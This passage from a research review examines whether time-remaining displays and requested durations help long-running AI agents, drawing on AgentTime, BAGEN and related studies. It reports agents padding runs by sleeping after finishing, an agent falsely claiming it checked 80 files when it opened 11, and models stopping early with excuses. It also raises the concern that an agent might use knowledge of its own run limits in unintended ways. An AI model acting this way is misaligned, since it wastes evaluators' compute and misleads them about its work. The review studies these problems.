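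The closest test is in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. Its agent works in a single session of up to 24 hours on prediction tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past machine-learning competitions. A tool reports the time left, the hardware available and how much of that hardware is in use. The researchers ablated the agent's tools, including this one.

The tool supplies both the time and hardware information, so removing it can't separate their effects. An agent without the tool may waste hours because it doesn't know the time or because it doesn't know its GPU is idle. Removing the tool also doesn't hide the time completely, since the total budget stays in the prompt and the agent can run a command to get the time of day.

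The run design also limits the signal's effect. The scaffold prompts the agent to continue whenever it tries to stop, so a clock isn't needed to prevent early stopping. The agent can register many submissions, and the one with the best validation score counts, so a late failure does little harm. A time display might matter more in PostTrainBench, where agents can stop early and evaluators grade the model left at the end.

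Small effects would be hard to detect. On 14 of these tasks, the standard agent earned a medal in 55.7% of runs, with a 95% interval from 48% to 63%.

In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the standard agent runs pilot experiments and receives an exaggerated figure for the time left. When the researchers gave it the true figure, it made fewer Python calls and ran shorter experiments. So a research agent can adjust the size of its experiments to the time it believes it has, which the launch decision requires. But the researchers compared a true figure with a false one, so the result doesn't establish what the agent would do with no figure.

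### An experiment to fill the gap

A good test would use PostTrainBench or something like it and cross information with advice. All agents would know the total limit and could check a clock, as they usually can in practice. After each tool result, the scaffold would add a line of similar length for every group:

| | No time left shown | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | A neutral log message | The hours and minutes left |
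| Advice | Save a working model early, time a short trial before a long job, and leave time for evaluation | The same advice and the time left |

The advice has to make sense without the number, unlike the Budget Tracker's levels. The neutral message should have several wordings, in case one happens to help or hurt. The average effect of the information is then:

½ × [(S₁₀ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₀₁)]

and the effect of advice is the same calculation with the roles swapped. The researchers should use at least two limits, such as three hours, which would cut many runs short, and ten hours, which many agents don't use up. A display could help with overruns at the shorter limit and with early stopping at the longer one. They should also record the predicted length of each job at launch, the time of the first valid submission and the time left when the agent stops, so that a change in score has an explanation.

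If the benchmark average varies by 2.5 points between repeated passes, as Rank and colleagues found for one agent, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect requires about 49 passes in total. Each pass has 28 runs, so at roughly $45 for a ten-hour run, the experiment would cost about $62,000 for one agent and one limit.

An experiment that needs much less compute could come first. Researchers could take saved transcripts from just before an agent launches a training job, add a line stating that one, three or six hours remain, and ask the model for its next command many times without running any of them. They could then estimate how long each planned job would take from the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it. If the planned length doesn't change with the time shown, the display is unlikely to improve launch decisions. If it does change, the full experiment would still be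 needed to test whether better-sized jobs lead to higher scores.

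## Experiments that ask agents to work for a set time

A requested duration gives an agent a target, which a countdown alone does not, so researchers can check directly whether the agent acts on it. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for periods from one minute to 60 hours. Every agent could read a clock, so the experiment shows how well agents use time information they can look up, but not the added effect of displaying the time.

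### How the experiment worked

The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks. Fifty-two are exam questions, including 28 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the others involve writing code, operating desktop software, editing slides or finding information on the web. Few resemble a long research run. Two tasks come from PostTrainBench, three from PaperBench and 12 from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers.

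Ofengenden and Andriushchenko chose three durations for each task, each usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. They chose the shortest so that it might be too short for the task, and the longest so that it would be more than enough. Each agent did every task once at each duration, starting afresh each time, for a total of 666 runs per agent.

The only change to the prompt was a short instruction at the end, which asked the agent to "work on this task for a full" number of minutes or hours, with the goal "to complete the task to the best of your ability". These two requests can conflict. If an agent is asked to work for 20 minutes and answers an exam question in 30 seconds, it has completed the task but still has 19 and a half minutes to fill.

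The researchers removed the original benchmarks' time limits and budgets, so the agent decided when to stop. A timer outside the agent's container (its isolated computing environment) started when the task arrived and stopped when the session ended. The agent could not see or change it. For the exam questions, which came with no other tools, the researchers supplied a clock that the agent could call.

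All three runs of a task had the same hidden cutoff, set at twice the longest requested time, and 41 runs reached it. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest, so an agent could work for up to 32 times the requested time on the shortest request but only twice the time on the longest.

### How closely the agents kept to the request

A run counted as on time if it lasted between 0.95 and 1.05 times the requested duration. Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code, and the two OpenAI models worked in Codex. The slope in the last column measures how much an agent's runtime changed with the request (1 is ideal):

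| Agent | Runs | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 666 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 666 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 | 659 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

Fable's total leaves out seven runs in which it refused the task within 30 seconds.

Fable ran long on 79% of the shortest requests, with a median runtime of 1.8 times the requested time, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, with a median of 0.3 times. GPT-5.6 Sol ran long on 91% of the shortest requests but was on time for 64% of the longest.

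Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests, and the 5% rule makes these look worse than they are. In the individual results for 18 exam questions, Astra typically finished about 10 seconds late on a 75-second request and 10 to 20 seconds late on a 20-minute one. The rule allows less than four seconds of error on 75 seconds but a minute on 20 minutes, so it counts only the first delay as a miss.

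An agent asked to work for "a full" 20 minutes can also reasonably run slightly over. Astra worked for at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of runs, compared with 87% for Sol and 45% for Fable. Running over would be dangerous under a hard limit, however. In one programming task with an 80-minute request, Astra stopped after 80.8 minutes, so a hard limit of 80 minutes would have cut it off before it finished. An evaluator who enforces a limit should request a duration shorter than the limit, or ask the agent to finish before a stated time.

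### Measuring the response to a longer request

The within-task slope compares runs of the same task. The researchers fit the line:

log(runtime) = a + b × log(request)

where a can differ from task to task and b is the slope. If b is 1, doubling the request doubles the runtime. If b is 0, the request has no effect. A request 16 times longer multiplies the runtime by 16ᵇ, which gives 12.1 for Astra, 5.0 for Sol and 1.9 for Fable.

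The researchers also calculated a pooled slope by fitting one line through all the runs, regardless of task. They requested longer work times for harder tasks, which take longer anyway, so even an agent that ignored the request would have a positive pooled slope. Fable's pooled slope of 0.59 is therefore not enough to show that it responded moderately to the requested time.

Suppose an agent always takes 5 minutes on a question and 80 minutes on a program, whatever the request:

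| Task | Requests | Runtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes | 5, 5 and 5 minutes |
| Program | 20, 80 and 320 minutes | 80, 80 and 80 minutes |

The within-task slope is 0 because each task's runtime never changes. A single line through all six points has a slope of 0.6, almost exactly Fable's pooled slope.

Fable's response to the requested duration depended heavily on the kind of task. Its within-task slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of open-ended work, where an agent can nearly always improve the result, and 0.16 on the other 13. These slopes imply that, for a requested duration 16 times longer, Fable would work about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks and 1.6 times longer on the rest. The open-ended benchmarks, which include PostTrainBench and PaperBench, supply only 31 of the 222 tasks, so Fable's overall result is a poor guide to how it would respond to a requested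 duration in a research evaluation.

An agent can have a high slope and still stop much too early. On one task from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests with optimisation problems, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its runtime rose about as fast as the requested time, but it stopped after roughly a third of that time in each run. An evaluator could in principle correct for this by asking for three times as long, but a correction based on one task might not hold for others.

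Cole and colleagues found that two Claude models also stopped on their own in OWE-Bench. To test whether the stated time affected the agent, they varied the time budget given to Claude Opus 5.5 and kept the task and tools the same. The model read its deadline early in the run and paced its work to fit. This is good evidence that stating a budget can change how a model works on a long task, even if the model tends to stop early. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all the time allowed under every limit, and ran commands in the background to keep working while they waited.

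Using more of the time didn't guarantee a better result. In OWE-Bench, Fable 5.2, which stopped on its own, matched Astra at a quarter of the full time limit and led it by 10 points at the full limit. In AgentTime, Fable 5.1 and Sol had nearly the same average score (54.6% and 55.6%), although Sol kept much closer to the requested time.

### Whether the model or the scaffold matters

Astra and Sol both worked in Codex, so the gap between them comes from the models. Fable worked in a different scaffold, which could explain some of its result. To find out, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 longer tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. They could compare 98 runs for each model:

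| Model | Scaffold | On time | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |

Moving to Codex raised each model's slope by about 0.15. Astra's slope was about 0.7 higher than Fable's in both scaffolds, so most of the difference comes from the model.

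The scaffold still affected how long the agents worked. Fable's runs lasted a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, and it wrote about 1.6 times as much on the exam questions. It was correct in 43 of the 54 question runs in Codex and 48 in Claude Code, so the extra work did not visibly help.

Astra's on-time rate fell sharply in Claude Code, and all of its misses there were late. Its median step on the exam questions took 25 seconds. An agent can react to a clock only between steps, so a model with 25-second steps can't reliably hit a 75-second target to within four seconds. Step length matters much less when the target is ten hours.

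The swapped runs also went through a different provider, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. To see what this changed, the researchers repeated 55 question runs through OpenRouter in the original scaffolds. Fable's deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95, about as much as it fell when Fable changed scaffolds, while its slope barely changed. The slope is therefore the safer measure of the scaffold's effect.

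A larger limitation of the swap for research tasks is that none of its 34 tasks comes from the five open-ended benchmarks, where Fable's slope was high. The result shows that the model matters more than the scaffold on tasks with a definite end. The scaffold could matter more on open-ended work, for example if it makes waiting for a training job easy or difficult.

Part of Fable's timing error on short requests comes from starting its count late. On two hard questions, it first checked the clock between 35 seconds and 11 minutes into the run, then counted the requested time from that reading. A start time in the prompt might reduce this error, because the agent could subtract it from its first reading to find how much time had passed. It would probably do little about Fable's early stopping on long requests, since an agent that believes it has finished can stop early even when it knows the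 exact time.

Fable's behaviour on exam questions fits this explanation. When asked to work on one GPQA question for 75 seconds, it took about 95 seconds. When asked to work for 5 minutes and for 20 minutes, it took only 35 and 40 seconds respectively. Given the same three requests, Astra worked on the question for 1.4, 5.1 and 20.2 minutes.

### Finishing on time without working

An agent can meet a requested duration by waiting, so the researchers read the transcripts of on-time runs, excluding the exam questions. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the time or if a job it needed was still running then.

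All four of Fable's on-time runs met this standard, but only 11 of Astra's 49 did. In 24 of the others, Astra re-checked earlier work, and in the remaining 14 it ran a command to wait after it appeared to have finished. Three of Sol's 13 on-time runs also ended with a wait. So although Astra kept time best, it spent much of the extra time on something other than improving its result.

Across the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent slept in 14 (9%) and re-checked earlier work in 74 (47%). This larger group includes exam questions and runs that missed the requested time, so its 9% is much lower than the 29% (14 of 49) among on-time runs on longer tasks. Both sleep shares count only waiting by explicit command, because a gap in the transcript could also mean that the model was still reasoning.

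Re-checking may find errors, but it may also have little to do with the requested duration. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes Astra as thorough in testing its code and suggests a prompt to stop it from repeating tests without a reason. The researchers would also need to count re-checks in runs without a requested duration to learn how many the request caused.

Most of the on-time runs they read came from CORE-Bench and two benchmarks of command-line work, TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench. Tasks in all three usually have a point at which they are done. An agent fine-tuning a model can always start another experiment, so it may sleep less often. But agents also wait on open-ended tasks when they think no improvement is left. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents trying to speed up a GPU program repeatedly declared their versions optimal and waited,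 despite restarts and prompts to continue. After a restart, an agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and usually repeated that decision.

A time-remaining signal is unlikely to help an agent that has time left but no idea it considers worth trying. A fresh conversation or new feedback on its work seems more promising. In one of the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent considered six approaches and ruled out each within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline and never changed its approach again, even though it checked its budgets frequently.

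### Whether longer requests raised the score

The longest and shortest requested durations produced the same score on 62% of tasks for Fable, 63% for Sol and 64% for Astra. The longest duration was typically 16 times the shortest, but it produced a higher score on only 23% to 25% of tasks.

Some of those gains must be luck. Astra scored higher with the longest request on 23% of tasks, so it must have scored lower on about 13%. If chance caused all of those losses, and chance produces gains as often as losses, the extra time helped on only about 10% of tasks. Some of the losses could also be real, for example if an agent made good work worse while trying to fill the time. The researchers ran each task only once per duration, so they can't separate these explanations.

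Repeating the runs would help, but it is expensive. Astra's 666 runs cost about $12,000 in model fees at list prices, so repeating each one twice would have cost about another $24,000.

The tasks also limit how much extra time can raise scores. About half (110 of 222) are scored either 0 or 100%, so a longer run can raise the score only by turning a failure into a success. Astra already answered 96% of the GPQA runs correctly, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On AssistantBench, where agents search the web for answers, no agent averaged more than 11%, so time was probably not what these agents lacked.

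Time did seem to matter on a task from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for 60. Stopping early can therefore lower the score a lot, though this is a single pair of runs and part of the difference could be chance.

OWE-Bench has better evidence that more time helps on long tasks. In a randomised test on five tasks, Cole and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 and Sol either once with the full time limit or twice with half the limit each, submitting whichever of the two attempts scored better on the example cases that came with the task. The single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the submitted half-length attempt (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). Opus scored higher with the full limit even though it tended to stop early.

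*Stateless Language Agents* reports that agents at first improve faster than they would by sampling independent attempts, but fall behind as the session grows, so several shorter sessions can do better than one long session with the same token budget. Long sessions use tokens faster as their history grows, so two half-length runs can use fewer tokens than one full-length run even when they take the same number of hours. This result may therefore be compatible with the finding that longer sessions do better.

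### Runs that left nothing to grade

In AgentTime, 56 runs (3% of the total) left nothing to grade and scored 0. Either the agent saved no answer, submission or trained model, or its work disappeared when the run ended. Six of these runs came from PostTrainBench, the most relevant benchmark, and made up about a third of its 17 runs.

The published results count runs where the agent never saved a model together with runs whose saved work was lost, so it is unclear how much of this was the agents' fault. Still, most agents in the experiment stopped by themselves, so they had a chance to save a model first. Asking an agent to work for a full 30 hours doesn't ensure a valid submission at the end.

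The average scores on PostTrainBench are hard to interpret for the same reason. Astra averaged 75.9% over four graded runs, Sol 30.7% over six, and Fable 0% over three. These averages count runs that left nothing as 0, whereas PostTrainBench normally gives them the base model's score, so they aren't comparable with the original averages.

Only PostTrainBench and METR's public tasks, with two tasks each, also had requests longer than 8.3 hours. AgentTime therefore provides a lot of evidence on requests of minutes or a few hours, but very little on the ten-hour runs common in research evaluations. It tested three agents from two companies, at maximum reasoning effort and with one wording of the request. A request to work "for up to" 20 minutes might produce quite different behaviour, particularly from Astra, which follows the tested wording closely.

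### What an evaluator should ask for

Whether an agent should use all of its time depends on the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that a user with a closed question would prefer the answer as soon as possible, while a user who asks for an hour of optimisation expects an hour of work. By that standard, when the models were asked to spend five minutes on a question, Fable's 35-second answer was arguably more helpful than Astra's five-minute one, although Fable's counts as a miss in their measure of on-time runs.

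A research benchmark is usually closer to the optimisation case, because the evaluator wants to learn what the agent can achieve with the budget. Evaluators sometimes prompt agents by hand to use all of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that GPT-5.5 was prompted to continue each time it stopped before the time ran out. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends automating this with a "Ralph loop", which sends an agent back to work when it stops and prompts it to check whether the task is really finished. Anthropic has seen models complete part of a task and then give an excuse for stopping, and says the loop can get them to acknowledge that the work isn't good enough.

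Such a loop is useful when the agent stopped too soon, but when the agent has finished, it encourages the padding seen in AgentTime. Suppose an agent with a 20-hour budget gets its final result after six hours. If it stops and explains why, the evaluator saves 14 hours of GPU time, worth $35 to $42 at the prices Rank and colleagues give. If it sleeps instead, the evaluator pays for those hours, and the record makes it look as if the agent needed all 20.

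An early finish is only useful if the agent reports its work honestly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) about a user who asked Claude Code to check 80 files and fix any problems. The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one case, and the user had not set a duration. Still, it shows why evaluators can't take an agent's claim that it has finished as evidence that more time wouldn't help.

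Ofengenden and Andriushchenko argue that evaluations should test agents' honesty about time, as well as whether they work for the set duration. They leave open whether agents tell users when they finish early or wait. They also note that control over runtime is a potential safety concern, because an agent could use knowledge of its own run limits for purposes its developers didn't intend.

A better instruction for a research evaluation might set a maximum time, ask the agent to continue while it expects another experiment to help, and require it to report when its result last improved and how long it waited. The evaluator could check that report against the times the submission files changed. Comparing this instruction with one that asks for "a full" number of hours on the same tasks would show whether permission to stop early makes agents more honest about finishing or only makes them stop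 sooner.

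## Whether agents can estimate their own time and budget

A countdown is useful only to an agent that can estimate how long its remaining work will take. Researchers have asked agents for estimates before a task, after it and at every step in between. Agents estimated well when they could read the time from a clock or a log, and usually badly when they had to predict.

### Forecasts made before starting

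Besides asking agents to work for a set time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same three agents how many minutes each of the 222 AgentTime tasks would take them. Each agent then did the task in a separate session, with no limit and no requested duration. The separation matters because an agent that has just forecast 30 minutes could work for 30 minutes to match its forecast.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median natural runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast ÷ runtime | Deviation |
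|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 |

The averages in the fifth column are geometric means. People tend to make the opposite error, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

Much of Sol's error is a consistent overestimate, which a scaffold could correct by dividing Sol's forecasts by three. If the errors are log-normal, this would lower Sol's deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help Fable or Astra. Even after correction, all three agents would typically miss by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8, because their errors vary so much from task to task.

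The three median forecasts are identical, but each agent's forecasts rose with the actual runtime. Forecasts that grow in proportion to runtime have a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale, and the slopes were 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. This is a fairly easy test because AgentTime mixes exam questions with large programming projects, so an agent can get a slope near 1 just by expecting the projects to take longer than the questions.

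Earlier models did much worse on a narrower set of tasks. In a preliminary study on ProgramBench, the forecasts of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 clustered around 90 minutes, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19, so they did little to separate long tasks from short ones. Opus 4.8 still looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 made similar forecasts, but its runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

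More information about the task didn't make Opus 5's or Sol's time forecasts consistently more accurate. Both models made forecasts for the same programs from the task description alone, then with the documentation, then with access to the working environment. Sol's forecasts grew longer with each addition.

Agents' time estimates seem to reflect that they work faster than people, at least on long tasks. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take either them or a skilled professional, keeping the rest of the question the same. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the estimates by only about 10%. On short tasks, neither model gave shorter estimates for itself than for a person, which may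 be one reason so many forecasts in the main experiment were too high.

### Keeping to a duration and forecasting one

Astra typically missed requested durations by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. To follow a requested duration, an agent compares the clock with the number in its prompt and decides whether to continue. Each time it checks the clock, it can correct earlier errors, and it can fill spare time by re-checking its work or sleeping.

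To forecast its time, an agent must predict how many steps it will take, how long each will last and when it will consider the result good enough. Later clock readings can't correct a forecast the agent has already acted on. Good forecasting doesn't guarantee good timekeeping either, since Fable 5.1 was the best forecaster of the three and by far the worst at keeping to a requested time.

To decide whether to launch a training job, an agent has to forecast how long the job will take. It can stop a job that is running late, but it can't stretch or shorten the job along the way, as it can with its own work. Astra's good timekeeping in AgentTime is therefore little evidence that it would choose jobs of the right size.

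### Estimating time already spent

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. They used 23 tasks, 10 each from CORE-Bench and GPQA and three from TUA-Bench, and removed sources of time information in stages:

| Condition | What the agent had |
|---|---|
| Clock | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time |
| Usual tools | The finished session and its usual tools |
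| No tools | The finished session only |
| Replayed transcript | A copy of the transcript, with the model's reasoning, sent to the model outside its scaffold |
| Scrubbed transcript | The same copy without timestamps, other time cues or reasoning |

With the clock, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little over the next three conditions, and Sol's deviation was still only about 1.07. In the scrubbed condition, Sol's deviation rose about fivefold to 5.38. Astra's rose about 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6.

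These agents evidently relied on the time cues in their transcripts and had little independent sense of time, but the scrubbed condition removed the model's reasoning as well as the time cues. Nearly all of the work on an exam question is reasoning, so the agent would have seen little more than the question and its answer. Excluding exam questions, the scrubbed deviations were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The commands and results that remain in the transcript of a longer task are probably a rough guide to elapsed time. Without time cues, Astra often gave no number, and the researchers had to ask again for a best guess in 29 of 46 cases.

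Counting the events in an agent's transcript can estimate its runtime as well as asking the agent. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per scaffold, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates after the run had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48.

To estimate how much work is left, an agent also needs to know how good its work is so far. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores by about 20 points on average. Sol sometimes rated its programs in the mid-90s when they passed fewer than half of the tests, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points. An agent that believes it is nearly finished will see little use for another three hours, even if it can track time accurately.

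### Four experiments on short tasks

Garikaparthi tested whether models can estimate how long they take on 68 tasks, such as debugging a function, summarising an article or writing a story. Most take a model 1 to 90 seconds in a single reply, so the estimates don't have to account for long-running tools. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its time in seconds before doing the task. In the second, it had to say which of two tasks would take it longer:

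| Model | Median estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on 26 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 58% |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 54% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o greatly overestimated their times, and the small models' estimates had no clear relation to the actual times. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its overestimate shrank from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, probably because the model took longer, which brought its actual time closer to its estimate.

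The models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then selected the 26 harder pairs, in which simple rules fail, including 11 where the task that looked harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly on two of these 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, but with four models tested, the probability that at least one would do so by guessing is about 12%. The result is weak evidence that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. The near-perfect results on random pairs may matter more for planning, because an agent choosing between experiments mostly needs to detect large differences.

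In the third experiment, the models estimated how long a task had taken after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, and OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27. Garikaparthi considers OLMo's near match a coincidence, because its estimates didn't rise and fall with the actual times.

The fourth used six tasks with tools, such as building a web page or repairing a project with several files. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted about ten minutes, and its forecasts for those were much closer, at 0.4 to 2 times the actual time. Afterwards, however, it estimated that these runs had lasted seconds, at most 5% of the actual time.

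These recollections are far worse than the ones in AgentTime. The models are older, and Garikaparthi's follow-up question contained the task and an excerpt of the output that may have left out the time cues in a full transcript. The two results are compatible if models can read elapsed time from a record but can't sense it without one.

Garikaparthi also told GPT-5 how far off its estimate had been on one task. The model's average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. Some of this improvement may come from differences between the two sets of tasks, and individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

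### Judging time from the length of text

Text length is a possible substitute for a clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed models two replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. They used 300 pairs, and in the versions without timestamps the prompt stated that one model had written both replies at a constant speed. Some versions added token counts or timestamps, and in some the timestamps showed the longer reply taking less time. These are the shares of correct answers, with two models in each group:

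| Information given | 7–8 billion parameters | 70–72 billion parameters | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies only | 67–80% | 84–91% | 88–92% |
| Token counts | 93–99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 77–81% | 94–97% | 99% |
| Timestamps that contradict length | 27–48% | 74–83% | 98–99% |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13–16% | 40–49% | 94–99% |

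The models can clearly connect longer text with more time, especially when they see the counts. But they are told that speed is constant and only have to pick which reply took longer, so a model could answer correctly without knowing whether a reply took two seconds or two minutes.

The contradictory versions are closer to research work, where a command that prints one line may have run for hours. The models without extended reasoning often judged time by the length of the text even though they had the correct timestamps, and they did worse when accurate token counts were added. The two reasoning models almost always used the timestamps. Wang and colleagues tested only open models, so the results for the reasoning models are probably the better guide to current agents.

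In a separate navigation game, models saw at each step how much time was left before a bomb went off, and 500 tokens of reasoning used up 5 seconds. Two of the four models wrote less as the time ran down, one was brief throughout, and one wrote less after its first step even in a version with no time limit. A countdown may shorten some models' reasoning, but that would save a research agent only minutes in a run spent mostly on training.

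### Estimating the budget still needed

An agent in the middle of a run has to estimate the work that remains, Rₖ in the notation used earlier. Lin and colleagues tested this directly in BAGEN, in three steps:

1. The agent does the task without a budget limit, while software records each turn and what it costs.
2. The researchers replay the run up to turn k and show the same model the budget and its usage so far. The model either gives a lower and an upper bound on the budget still needed, or answers that finishing within the budget is impossible. They repeat this for every turn except the last.
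3. They compare each answer with what the recorded run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

When the run succeeds, a range earns points only if it contains the true remaining amount R, and a narrower range earns more:

score = max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R)

If the run uses 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because its width equals the number of tokens used, and a range of 1,100 to 1,200 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000.

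The researchers used separate queries on recorded runs because estimating during the run would itself use tokens. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget | Highest task success | Ranges most often correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid | 2,500 tokens | Opus, 56% | Opus, 46% |
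| Search-R1 | Answer questions by searching | 3,500 tokens | Opus, 76% | Sonnet, 37% |
| SWE-bench | Fix issues in real software | Tokens, in runs of up to 160 turns | Opus, 72% | GPT-5.2, 44% |
| Warehouse | Manage a company's stock and cash | Dollars, weeks and storage space | Not applicable | Gemini, 50% |

Even the best estimator's ranges contained the true amount only about half the time. Each query included the budget and the usage so far, which is the information a countdown supplies, so these errors come from forecasting the remaining work.

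Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between task success and budget-awareness, and conclude that they are different abilities. It is unclear which measure of budget-awareness they used, because one passage refers to how often the ranges were correct and another to judging whether the task could finish. They also say the correlation covers 20 combinations of model and environment, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15. The published figures for those 15 give a correlation of about 0.45 on either measure. With so few points, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Their table gives stronger evidence that the abilities differ, since the most successful agent was the best estimator in only one of the three environments.

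In every environment, all five agents underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to recognise that a run would fail. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to estimate budgets in Sokoban. After training on examples, its accuracy at judging whether a run could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it estimated improved less, and contained the true amount only 47% of the time even after further training with reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to estimate in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another, so practice on puzzles is unlikely to teach an agent how long a training run takes.

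### Stopping when the agent gives a warning

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the agent judged the task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would have saved the most, but it also wrongly judged the task impossible most often, in 6.6% of its estimates during successful runs. Opus would have saved the least, and its error rate was 2.2%.

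For example, suppose that 60 of 100 equally expensive runs succeed. Stopping early saves half the cost of the 40 failures but loses three successes, so the total cost falls by 20% and the cost per success by about 16%. The real benefit would be smaller because this calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every turn. The researchers also didn't test the rule on live runs or use the saved tokens for new attempts.

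The rule suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. PostTrainBench has no pass mark, so an agent can rarely conclude that its task is impossible. A warning that the current training job won't finish in time would be more useful, and the agent should then shorten the job and carry on.

### Which way the errors go

Estimates of minutes or seconds from the leading models were mostly too high, but BAGEN's estimates of remaining budget were mostly too low. There are several possible explanations:

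- Training data contain many statements about how long tasks take people, which would push estimates of time upwards. Statements about how many tokens a task needs are presumably much rarer.
- An agent halfway through a task may expect its current plan to work and leave out the cost of repairs. This would especially affect runs that later fail.
- A guess that varies too little is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks by a factor of 1.8, and its estimates for the hardest were only 0.4 times the actual time.

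None of the studies tests these explanations against each other, so an evaluator shouldn't apply a correction from one kind of task to another. The direction of the error matters when an agent responds to a countdown. An agent that overestimates the remaining work will cut its plans or stop while it still has time, and one that underestimates it will start work it can't finish.

### Forecasting a training job

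None of these studies measured how well agents forecast a training job. Garikaparthi's single-reply tasks and the comparisons by Wang and colleagues cover only text generation. BAGEN budgets tokens, and a job that runs for hours and prints little uses few of them. The weeks in its Warehouse are simulated. AgentTime's forecasts include some tasks with long-running programs, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report only the deviation across all tasks. Most of their tasks are short, so the agent's thinking and writing probably take up much of the time.

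The deviation of 2.9 therefore describes how well Astra predicts its own work. A training job may be much easier to predict, because its length is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The agent sets the number of steps and can measure the time per step in a short trial. The AgentTime result on finished runs suggests that agents can read such a measurement accurately when it is in the transcript.

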